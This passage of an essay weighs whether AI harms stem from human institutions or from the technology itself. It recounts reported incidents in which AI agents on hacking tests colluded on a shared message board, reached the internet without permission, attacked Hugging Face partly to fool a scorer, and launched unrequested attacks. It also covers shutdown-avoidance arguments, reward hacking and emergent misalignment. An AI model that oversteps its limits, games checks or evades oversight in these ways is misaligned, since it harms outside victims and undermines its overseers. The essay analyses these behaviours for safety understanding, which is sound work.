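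The paper starts from the fact that economies and states serve people tolerably well. Voting and shopping are part of the reason, but the larger part is that neither an economy nor a state can yet run without people. In the United States, workers' pay amounts to about 60 per cent of GDP, the value of everything the country produces, and consumers' spending to about 70 per cent. AI could weaken this dependence step by step:

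1. AI systems become better or cheaper than people at most work, including management. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't.
2. A smaller share of income goes to workers. Unless governments redistribute on an unprecedented scale, people have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what they want.
3. Governments collect more of their taxes from AI profits and less from workers. They also need fewer human soldiers, police officers and clerks, so it costs them less to ignore the public.
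4. Companies that profit from the change use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the earlier steps harder to reverse.

People could lose their influence over the economy to AI even if nobody wants that to happen. In the milder outcome, they may stay comfortable as the economy booms. In the worse one, AI systems outcompete them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction, and say nobody has a concrete plan for preventing it.

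Their main historical evidence comes from "rentier states", which live on oil or similar revenue and so depend less on their citizens. They say these governments tend to be less responsive. Political scientists dispute how general this is. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that oil had not generally made them more autocratic, though others replied that the damage appears from the 1970s onwards. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The argument also has trouble explaining pensioners, who do little paid work and no fighting, yet politicians court their votes.

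These examples suggest that good institutions can outlast the dependence that helped create them. But Norway still relies on human soldiers, judges and oil workers, and somebody has to make a government honour the pensioners' votes. Kulveit and colleagues point out that we have never seen a state that could do without human labour, so neither side has a real precedent.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out a different weakness: stories of gradual disempowerment assume that technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. This is a strong assumption, because a country where most voters have lost their jobs may interfere with its data centres, and companies whose customers have no income will struggle to pay for new ones. Kulveit and colleagues also expect resistance, but they think the companies' growing wealth would help to defeat it. They give a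 reason to expect a political fight, but much less reason to be sure who would win.

Greed and ambition cause much of the harm in both accounts, as the social-flaw claim predicts. But ambitious kings had to keep enough soldiers on their side. If technology frees the next ruler from that need, it must be part of the explanation too.

### The same AI in Denmark

In the 2021 interview, Chiang thought we would fear a new technology much less if the whole world ran on the principles of a country like Denmark, with universal health care, child care and perhaps a basic income. He didn't claim that every technology would become harmless. His thought experiment suggests we could test the social-flaw claim by keeping the AI the same, making the institutions fairer and seeing which harms shrink.

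The harm from losing a job should shrink most. A Dane with unemployment insurance can usually draw benefits for up to two years, and she keeps her health care. A graduate who can't find a first job in programming would still have to look for another career, but she would have health care while she looked.

Oppressive monitoring at work should also decrease where employees have the power to refuse it. State surveillance is less certain to decrease. In 2024, Amnesty International reported that Denmark's welfare authority used up to 60 algorithmic models to look for benefit fraud, and warned that the models could discriminate against people with foreign connections. A generous state has more payments to check, so a welfare system needs strong privacy law as well as good intentions.

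Making a country fairer would do little to prevent espionage, since a foreign agency can attack a Danish hospital as easily as an American one. Even if every government became fair, a criminal gang could still misuse the same AI agent.

Coups would become harder if no small group controlled the most powerful AI systems, but free child care wouldn't help anyone detect a secret loyalty in a military model. A basic income would protect people from the poverty that the worst version of gradual disempowerment would bring. But it wouldn't restore the influence they had when the state needed their work and taxes, and they would depend on payments that the government had less reason to keep making.

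Fairer institutions would probably reduce unintended harm only to the extent that they were also more careful. A cooperative that shares its profits equally could still ask an AI agent to cut its computing bill and lose its payroll records as a result.

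## Is the fear of AI a projection of human rivalry?

Some people would probably still fear machines even in a country with fair institutions, because of how humans think about rivals. We compete for status, mates and jobs. Several psychologists and AI researchers believe that people project this rivalry onto AI, seeing a human motive in the machine.

Experiments can show whether people react to machines as they would to a rival group of people, but not whether the machines would behave like rivals.

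### Robots that look too human

Gray, Yam and colleagues write in *The Psychology of Robots and Artificial Intelligence* that people perceive two kinds of threat from other groups. A realistic threat endangers a group's survival, income or power, while a symbolic threat endangers its identity or values. They add that people can feel threatened even with little objective basis.

A robot that looks just like a person might be a symbolic threat, because it blurs the line between humans and machines. *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, by Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten, tested this idea on 182 Italians. Each participant saw photographs of one kind of robot: plainly mechanical robots, humanoids with a human shape but visible machinery, or androids built to copy a human body. Participants then used a seven-point scale to rate their agreement with four statements, such as that the robot would soon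 control humans. The average was 2.19 for mechanical robots, 2.62 for humanoids and 3.23 for androids. Since 4 meant "neither agree nor disagree", participants on average disagreed with the statements even for androids, though less strongly than for the other robots.

In a second study, 51 psychology students, 49 of them women, rated all three kinds, and androids scored 4.16. The students also thought androids blurred the boundary between humans and machines the most, and this rating accounted for part of the difference in perceived harm. The link is suggestive, but students who simply disliked the androids might have agreed with any criticism of them.

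The scale also makes it hard to tell what the participants feared. It combines a fear of people, in the statement that the robot could easily be used for evil, with a fear of machines, in the statement that robots would soon control humans. Ferrari and colleagues acknowledge that the scale covers different fears, but they found that the answers were closely correlated. People looking at a photograph of a robot may not separate the two fears.

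Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, showed 311 Americans a four-minute video made to look like a documentary. It included an interview with either an android modelled on its own engineer or NAO, a humanoid that nobody would mistake for a person. In every version, viewers learned that the new robots could lift weights and play tennis and chess. In half of them, they also heard that the robots did these things better than people. Participants then rated the threat from robots in general, again on seven-point scales:

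| What viewers heard | Robot in the video | Threat to jobs, safety and resources | Threat to human identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots outperform people | Android | 4.88 | 4.56 |
| Robots outperform people | Humanoid | 4.25 | 3.65 |
| No comparison with people | Android | 4.33 | 3.87 |
| No comparison with people | Humanoid | 4.49 | 3.74 |

Viewers found the android significantly more threatening than the humanoid only when they heard that robots outperform people. Hearing this made no significant difference to how threatening they found the humanoid. The researchers used only one robot of each kind, so something other than the android's human appearance, such as how friendly it seemed, could explain part of the result.

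If the result holds more widely, our feelings are a poor guide to how dangerous a machine is. We may be too afraid of an android that can barely walk, and not afraid enough of an AI agent that can break into a hospital's network, because the agent has no face.

### Do robots unite people?

In the film *Independence Day*, an alien attack unites the people of Earth. Jackson, Gray and Castelo (2020), in *Why having robot co-workers might make you less prejudiced*, suggest that robot workers might have a similar effect, because a neighbour of another religion may seem much like oneself when compared with a robot.

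*Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) reports six studies of this question, with 3,312 participants in total. In one study, 323 people read an article saying either that robots were taking more and more jobs or that robot workers were a fad. They then said which of four groups, such as immigrants or gay people, they would refuse to live near. Those who had read about the rise of robots rejected 0.38 groups on average, compared with 0.59 for those who had read that robot workers were a fad. The effect was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

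In another experiment, 599 people rated members of similar groups from 1 to 100 in roles such as doctor, politician and their child's spouse. Half of them also rated "an advanced humanoid robot" for each role, and they rated the humans nearly eight points higher than the other half did. I am not sure this shows less prejudice, because someone who has just considered a robot for a role may find any human acceptable by comparison.

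The third experiment is harder to explain away. In it, 729 people acted as treasurer of an imaginary community and divided bonuses averaging $100 each among its members. When the community was entirely human, white participants gave Black and Asian members $4.37 less than white members. When the community included robots, the gap was $1.50, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

To find out why this happens, Jackson and colleagues had 583 people write a few sentences about the growing robot workforce, an anxious moment or their breakfast. People who wrote about robots identified with about one more of twelve human groups than the others did, and people who identified with more groups were less prejudiced. Yet those who wrote about robots were no less prejudiced overall. The researchers suspect that a distracting new task, sorting groups into boxes, hid the effect, but there may also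 have been little effect.

There is more evidence on the other side. *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* covers twelve studies with 31,581 participants. In American and European data from 1986 to 2017, people who worried about automation had more negative attitudes towards immigrants. Jackson and colleagues themselves report that, among 37 nations, those with the most robots had grown more prejudiced. The findings on both sides could be true, because a robot in a thought experiment is only a stranger, while a robot in a factory leaves people competing for the remaining jobs.

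Agüera y Arcas thinks that our concern with rank makes us afraid of AI, but fear of AI may also make us more concerned with rank. PsyPost's *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort* reports on three experiments, the first with 270 Chinese participants, about whether the threat of robots makes people prefer a more hierarchical society. Yu, one of the researchers, said that it can, perhaps because people in a strict hierarchy behave more predictably. The effect was weaker when people thought society could manage robots well.

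### Are the Japanese unafraid of robots?

Fear of robots is not found everywhere, according to Joi Ito, a former director of the MIT Media Lab, though we might expect it to be if it came from a rivalry common to all humans. In the Lab's *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not*, he writes that he and other Japanese people are "kind of looking forward" to their robot overlords. He attributes this partly to Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, in which rocks, tools and houses have spirits and humans aren't special.

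Ito's other explanation is slavery. Slave owners in the West lived in fear that the people they oppressed would overthrow them, and Ito wonders whether Westerners now feel the same about robots. Japan never had slavery on an industrial scale. This is also a projection theory, but it traces the fear to a particular history rather than to our primate ancestry. The word "robot" gives it some support. It comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *Rossum's Universal Robots*, in which the robots revolt and kill almost everyone, and Antikythera notes that the Czech *robota* means forced labour.

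Studies of Japanese attitudes toward robots give little support to Ito's claim. Ferrari and colleagues describe a study in which 900 Japanese respondents commented on videos of humanoids and androids. Many feared that people would use the robots for evil, or that the robots threatened human relationships and identity. Like the Italians, Japanese participants found androids more threatening than humanoids. Yogeeswaran and colleagues cite two studies in which Japanese people disliked androids more than Americans or Australians did, and another that found few differences between Japanese and American attitudes. In 2007, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published a survey of 467 people from seven countries. The Americans were the least negative about robots and the Mexicans the most negative, while the Japanese were not especially positive. Many participants came from online groups for owners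 of Sony's robot dog, so the sample did not represent their countries well.

The results for AI products support Ito more. In a 2023 Ipsos survey of 31 countries, about a quarter of Japanese respondents said products and services using AI made them nervous, compared with about half of respondents overall. So Japanese people may well be calmer about AI software, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that they have no fear of robots.

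### Fear of people or fear of machines?

Surveys need to ask separately about fear of AI and fear of whoever controls it, because a general question about nervousness can't distinguish the two. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from August 2025, 77 per cent of Americans worried that someone could use AI to stir up political chaos. In a YouGov poll two months earlier, 43 per cent were concerned that AI might end the human race. The questions were too different for an exact comparison, and some respondents may have imagined extinction through misuse. Still, many Americans seem to have both worries. This fits the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, in which reading about catastrophe did not consistently make people care less about present harms.

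Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Seventy-three per cent thought that dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, warranted substantial or extreme concern, and the same share thought so about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. On a separate question, respondents gave a median estimate of 10 per cent for the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

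These answers are guesses about something that has never happened, and researchers who worry about the subject may have been more willing to reply. But the respondents build and study these systems, so it is hard to dismiss their concern as something picked up from films. A supporter of the projection argument could reply that AI researchers have the same primate instincts for rivalry as other people and may also project them onto AI.

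### Intelligence without ambition

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that stories of AI takeover project a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, and distinguishes it from wanting something. Humans have both intelligence and a taste for domination because natural selection, which is competitive, shaped us. Engineers design AI, so it need not have the same motives.

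In their 2019 article "Don't Fear the Terminator", AI pioneer Yann LeCun and neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate "any more than horns do". They argued that we tend to confuse intelligence with that drive because our ancestors used intelligence to win power over one another. In their view, AI never had to compete for power to survive and has no instinct to do so.

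Agüera y Arcas also explains what rank is for. Animals that live together would waste a lot of energy if they fought over every meal and mate. A dominance hierarchy avoids this because the animals agree in advance on who would win. This is useful for "half-clever monkeys of the same species", as he puts it, but it gives us no reason to expect different kinds of being to compete for rank.

All three arguments are right that intelligence doesn't bring ambition with it. Chess programs have been stronger than the best human players for about two decades, and none has shown any sign of ambition. This point is weaker for language models, which learn from what ambitious people have written and can imitate them, as Agüera y Arcas himself concedes.

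Many people who worry about AI agree with Pinker's main premise that almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with almost any final goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis and finds it alarming because a very intelligent system need not care about people at all. So he and Pinker disagree about what happens when a capable system has a goal that doesn't include power.

### You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead

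According to the thesis of **instrumental convergence**, very different goals give an agent the same reasons to stay running and to gain resources. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that unless its designers take special precautions, a robot built to play chess will resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, because all of these help it win. Bostrom later listed several means that would serve a wide range of goals, including self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent and gaining resources.

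The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch the coffee. Even without a fear of death or a wish to rule anyone, the robot has a reason to avoid being switched off, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Suppose the robot scores 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it fails, and there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves its switch alone, its expected score is 0.99. If it can disable the switch first without a penalty, its expected score is 1. A robot that always picks the action with the higher expected score will disable the switch.

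LeCun answered this example in an online debate after his article with Zador came out. He said the robot would have no reason to stay switched on once it had delivered the coffee, and that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine such an open-ended goal without safeguards. He added that engineers could build in more safeguards whenever the machine misbehaved in a way they hadn't foreseen.

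Safeguards can change the result. If the engineers deduct 0.05 for touching the switch, the robot's expected score is 0.95 if it disables the switch and 0.99 if it doesn't, so it leaves the switch alone. But if the chance that someone will switch it off rises to 10 per cent, leaving the switch alone is worth only 0.90, and the robot disables it. The penalty has to be larger than the risk of interruption, which the engineers may not know in advance. Adding safeguards later can also be difficult, because a robot that expects a new rule to stop it from fetching coffee has a reason to prevent the change.

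Russell doesn't think this makes dangerous machines inevitable. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want. If such a robot sees its owner reach for the off switch, it can take this as evidence that it was about to do something she would dislike, which gives it a reason to let her switch it off. That reason gets weaker as the robot becomes more certain about what she wants, or if it thinks she often presses the switch by mistake.

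### Three cases out of four

Russell's example covers only one of the many goals the thesis is about. In "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues studied mathematically how often staying switched on would be the best choice for an agent whose goal we know nothing about.

In a simple example, an agent can either switch itself off or stay on and then choose one of three other outcomes, A, B and C. We assign each of the four outcomes a value drawn independently at random from the same continuous distribution, so the chance of a tie is zero. The agent always chooses the outcome with the highest value.

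All four outcomes are equally likely to have the highest value in the draw, so switching off is best in one case out of four. In the other three, the best outcome is A, B or C, which the agent can reach only by staying on.

The result also holds without random draws. If any four different values make switching off the best choice, swapping the value of switching off with that of any of A, B or C makes staying on the best choice. So for every way of valuing the outcomes that favours switching off, three favour staying on. Turner and colleagues proved more general results by comparing rearrangements like these.

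The proportion grows with the number of outcomes that only a running agent can reach:

| Outcomes that require staying on | Share of cases in which staying on is best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3/4 |
| 9 | 9/10 |
| 99 | 99/100 |

The agent in this example stays on because that leaves more possibilities open, not because it has a survival instinct or values being on for its own sake. Money and computing power are useful to it for the same reason. This is a good answer to the claim that only a creature with a primate's ambitions would hold on to power.

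However, the example doesn't include any people. Staying on harms nobody unless the agent stops someone who needs to switch it off. The calculation also doesn't measure how much better staying on would be. If the difference in value is tiny, a small penalty for resisting would change the agent's choice.

The proportion also depends on how we count the outcomes. I treated being switched off as a single outcome, but an agent might care about what happens afterwards. If it can arrange for any one of three other programs to take over its work before it shuts down, there are three outcomes in which it is off and three in which it is on, and staying on is best in only half the cases.

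### Nobody draws a goal out of a hat

Developers train AI systems for particular purposes, so the systems' goals are not random draws from all possible goals. This is a serious objection to using the three-quarters figure as a prediction. If a company successfully trains its agent to shut down when told to, staying on will never be the agent's best option after someone gives that instruction.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questions how strong the argument is even if we assume random desires. In "Instrumental Divergence" (2024), he uses decision theory to work out which choices a rational agent would tend to favour. He finds a bias towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's present desires, and having more options later. He finds no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as gaining resources. He concludes that these results support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe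 weakly at best.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) criticise a related argument, which counts possible goals and concludes that most of them are dangerous. Similar counting would suggest that neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, can almost never learn anything useful. Far more of the possible networks would memorise their training examples and fail on new ones than would learn the underlying pattern. Yet trained networks often do learn the pattern, because training favours some solutions over others. Turner has since warned against applying his results about ideal agents to the systems people train.

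I think these critics are right that we can't infer from a count of possible goals how likely a real system is to resist being switched off. But training could make resistance either more or less likely. Suppose a developer rewards an agent only for finishing long tasks, so it gets nothing if interrupted. The agent may learn to avoid interruptions, even though nobody intended it to. The developer could also reward it for stopping when told to, but would then have to check whether it still stops in situations that never came up in training.

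Even in its weakened form, instrumental convergence gives us a reason to check whether AI seeks power. That is enough to defeat the strongest form of the projection argument, the claim that AI won't seek power because it has no primate instincts. Lacking those instincts rules out only one of the ways AI might come to seek power. To find out how often it does, we need to look at what AI agents do when their instructions and their tasks conflict.

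### Where fears and reassurances come from

AI could be dangerous even if Pinker is right that people fear it only because their ancestors had to watch out for ambitious rivals. Many people inherit a fear of heights, and falling from a cliff is still deadly. Philosophers call rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from the genetic fallacy.

The origin of a fear does matter in one way. If I learn that I would have felt the same fear whether or not the thing was dangerous, I should stop treating the fear as evidence of danger. The viewers in Yogeeswaran's experiment who felt more threatened by the android could reasonably discount some of that feeling once they learned how the video worked. They should then ask what the robots can do, which may or may not be reassuring.

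Ito grew up with Astro Boy, a friendly cartoon robot that the city of Niiza has registered as a resident. That may help explain why he looks forward to living with robots, but the origin of his optimism, like the origin of other people's fear, is not evidence of how safe robots will be.

Agüera y Arcas suspects that developers made chatbots servile partly to reassure us that we are "still top dog". When he programs with Google's Gemini, it often tells him that he is absolutely right and apologises for its oversights, although he makes considerably more mistakes than it does. If these apologies make users feel safe, that feeling comes from the same primate concern with rank that supposedly explains the fear of AI.

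## When an AI system does harm that nobody asked for, is the fault human?

The actions of AI agents are better evidence of danger than how they make us feel. In July 2026, about 700 agents belonging to OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, whose website developers use to share AI models and data. Nobody had asked them to. The attack looks like the unintended harm that the hazard claim describes. But people at OpenAI made a series of mistakes that let it happen, so supporters of the tool claim can cite it too.

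Two accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI. Two of the researchers came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them.

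### A test that some agents could not pass

The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent software with a particular weakness, which the agent must exploit to retrieve secret data called a flag. The instructions allowed no other method. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

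Some of the tasks were impossible by accident. On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of them found that it could leave messages on an internal service that the agents shared, and posted a request for ideas. Other agents soon found the message. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, found ways onto the internet, and on 11 July began breaking into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

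METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test, but according to METR they already had a way to work out the flags. They had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they got them. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the flags they already had.

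OpenAI puts more weight on the search for answers, which it calls a primary driver of the incident, but it also describes agents continuing for days because of the imaginary check. Both accounts rely on the reasoning the models wrote out before acting. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, most far too long for a person to read, so its researchers had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do much of the reading. METR warns that these agents made mistakes and often sided with the agents they were reading about. Why the models attacked is therefore less certain than that they did.

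Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, or unethical, and then joined it. One held back because nobody had authorised harm to an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might help the group, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. A few refused, but of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in.

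### The people who could have stopped it

The agents' behaviour is only half of the story. OpenAI's two reports also describe what people at the company did and failed to do:

- They ran the test without the safeguards that protect OpenAI's customers, because they wanted to measure what the models could do at full stretch. They also left off the monitors that read the models' reasoning.
- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant this was.
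- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using such a board, and the people on call advised that they didn't need to stop the run.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out the internal service. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the gaps it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents had a new message board a day later.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts much of this and says that some early signs should have led to a quicker response. There is hardly a responsibility gap here, since staff had seen the same kind of behaviour weeks before the attack.

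OpenAI also says that its monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It is referring to the monitors it was using in August, which it had improved after studying the attack. The July version might have done worse. Still, nobody had switched that version on, and running it would have been better even if it was mediocre.

The July attack alone can't show that such agents would be dangerous even when handled carefully, because it is doubtful that OpenAI took ordinary care. After earlier escapes, it should have expected another. Poor containment doesn't fully explain the harm, though, because it doesn't determine what the agents do once they are out.

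Human error explains more of the incidents at Anthropic. In July 2026, the company disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during hacking tests, and it later found a fourth incident. The same outside partner built the tests in all four cases. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but Anthropic explains that somebody had configured the tests wrongly and the connection was real. An agent that attacks what it believes to be a dummy target is doing more or less what people asked, like a soldier on an exercise who fires live rounds because somebody packed the wrong ammunition. A careful agent might notice that something was wrong, but most of the blame belongs to whoever misconfigured the tests.

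### Same request, different model

Researchers can test how much a model contributes to harm by giving different models the same human request. If the results differ, the request can't be the whole cause.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) came across a rough version of this comparison by accident. In a July 2026 test, it asked agents to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a flag. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks that the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they were not. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet.

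*More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) reports that AISI's investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Schneier calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. The counts suggest a large difference between the models but don't measure it, because one run can include several actions and a model that took the test more often had more chances to misbehave.

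The programmer Simon Willison blames the set-up. AISI had deliberately given the agents live internet access and turned off the filters that block hacking, so he found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets. AISI did find it surprising, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, though it conceded that its own choices had enabled the behaviour to some degree. Willison has a point, but every model in the test had the same set-up, and most runs involved no attack on a real target. The set-up doesn't explain why Mythos 5 attacked real targets so much more often than the other models. AISI published a further inquiry into Mythos 5's behaviour in October 2026, with the phrase "alignment failures" in the title.

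In September, AISI reported a safer version of the comparison, using simulations in which no real person or company could be harmed. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) describes tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, with the company's hacking filters off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that the real target relies on. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and their victims were outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs.

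Astra completed an unrequested attack more than four times as often as Sol. Part of the difference may be skill, because a more capable model will succeed more often even if it attempts no more attacks. Whether a model attacks more often or just succeeds more often makes little difference to the victim, but it matters a lot to the developer, because training a model to respect limits is different from making it less capable.

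OpenAI's own test ranked the two models the other way round. After the Hugging Face attack, the company built a version of ExploitGym with a decoy, to see whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond the target it was allowed to attack. OpenAI announced that Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the figures to one decimal place:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
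|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed an unrequested attack in simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: went beyond the permitted target | 48.2% | 0.0% |

Both results could be right. OpenAI had seen its agents fail in exactly this situation and had been working on training to stop it, so Astra may have learned to behave well there without learning to do so everywhere. It may also recognise some tests as tests. OpenAI says in the model's safety documentation that this possibility limits what its alignment results can show. A score of zero also has a margin of error. A model that misbehaves in 1 per cent of cases has about a one in twenty chance of showing no misbehaviour in 300 runs.

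Other evidence is just as mixed. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises the launch announcement for leaving out what independent testers had found. In their simulations, Astra invented fake identities, and sometimes asked for permission and then carried on without getting it. Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* adds that AISI still saw out-of-scope attacks in a minority of cases when the instructions made the limits explicit, so clearer instructions may help but were not enough to prevent every attack.

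These comparisons show that the model is one of the causes, and that its effect depends on the situation. We can learn very little about blame from them, because OpenAI made both models. If Astra is more dangerous in some circumstances, we still have to ask what its developers knew, what they checked and whom they let use it.

### Same model, different set-up

After the attack, OpenAI ran the opposite experiment, keeping the same model and changing what people put around it. The company measured how often the model tried to compromise the surrounding computer systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran in ChatGPT's usual harness (the software that connects it to its tools) with the usual system prompt (a set of standing instructions).

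This is the best evidence in the case for the people-first side. The same model, with the same abilities, became far less dangerous because of choices that people can make in advance. It also makes OpenAI look worse, since the company had these protections and wasn't using them. OpenAI left them off because a test of a model's full abilities has to let the model use those abilities. Such a test should be isolated from outside systems, just as carmakers keep crash tests off public roads. OpenAI thought its test was isolated, but by 7 July it had good reason to doubt that.

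The choice of tasks made a difference as well. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, which is 22 per cent, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. We can compare the two groups by dividing each one's share of the discussion by its number of tasks:

- unsolved tasks: 93 ÷ 198 = 0.47
- other tasks: 7 ÷ 700 = 0.01

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. OpenAI also found that agents with a larger reasoning allowance were more likely to join the board. People set the allowance and supplied the tasks, though they didn't know which tasks were impossible. An agent with an easy task and a small allowance would probably have finished without causing trouble.

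The model still mattered, because safeguards can only reduce a danger that is already there. The size of the effect shows how much people can do to limit the tendency, but the tendency remains when they forget the safeguards.

A hundredfold reduction may also leave considerable risk. Suppose a model tries to break out in half of its runs on very hard tasks, and safeguards cut this to one run in two hundred. In 20,000 such runs, the model would still make about 100 attempts, and OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in July. Most attempts would presumably fail, but one agent with a good idea can be enough if others can read its messages. In the July attack, a single agent started the message board that all the others used.

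The agents didn't all act alike, even with the same model and set-up. Most of those on the board joined the attack, but one declined, writing that breaking into the servers was "clearly unethical". OpenAI had built a system whose behaviour varied between runs, then run it a great many times without deciding which agents would refuse.

### A mirror of what people write

If a model brings a bad tendency to its task, one obvious possible source is the human writing it was trained on. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, argues in *The AI Mirror* (2024) that today's AI systems are mirrors. She thinks a language model reflects the patterns of human thought in its data without having a mind, just as a mirror shows a face without having one. The reflection is distorted, because some groups have left far more records than others, and it shows only the past. Vallor thinks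 AI threatens us, though not as a rival from outside. She fears that people will mistake the reflection for a second mind, lose confidence in their own judgement and let machines repeat old injustices.

Some AI failures fit this view very well. In 2018, Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental program for sorting job applications because it marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". The program had learned from ten years of applications, most of them from men, so anyone who wanted to understand its bias needed to study the history of hiring in the technology industry.

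The Hugging Face attack is harder to see as a reflection of humanity. Human writing gave the agents plenty of cheats, gangs and computer criminals as examples to copy, but it also contains honest people who give up on an impossible exam question. Anyone who makes the mirror argument needs to explain why the agents behaved like the first group and not the second.

One way to test it is to change the text a model learns from. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small language models, with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers each, from scratch on text with different amounts of discussion about AI. Some models read extra documents, written for the experiment, in which AI systems behaved badly, while others read extra documents in which AI systems behaved well. The researchers then described situations to the models and counted how often the models preferred a misaligned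 action.

Stories about bad AI made the models noticeably worse. Stories about good AI cut the misalignment score from 45 per cent to 9 per cent. When the researchers then trained the models as helpful assistants, the differences shrank but didn't disappear.

An earlier experiment at Anthropic supports the same conclusion. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents claiming that Claude often games its training. The documents didn't demonstrate how to do this, but the model became more likely to cheat. Further ordinary training removed the worst behaviour, such as overwriting the tests it was supposed to pass.

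These results support Vallor's claim that models reflect what people have written, and they give developers a practical way to respond. But choosing an answer on a page is very different from spending several days breaking into a company, and larger models may respond differently. The results also support the social-flaw claim less than they seem to, because the extra documents were about the vices of machines, many of them imaginary. To that extent, the models were picking up our fear of AI, not our greed or cruelty, and stories like Čapek's may have contributed slightly to the problem they describe.

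### Lessons that nobody meant to teach

The later stages of a model's training can introduce new faults. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe a strange example in *Emergent Misalignment*. They further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples of computer code. In each example, a user asked for help and the assistant supplied a program with a security hole, without mentioning the hole. None of the examples concerned politics, violence or the future of AI.

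The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave a bored user dangerous advice. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, a version of the work published in *Nature* in 2026, reports misaligned answers in up to half of cases for some models.

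In one comparison in the study, the code stayed the same, but the user explained that he needed insecure code for a class on computer security. A model trained on these examples showed almost no misalignment elsewhere. So the bad code alone didn't produce the bad answers, and it seems to have mattered that the assistant was deceiving somebody.

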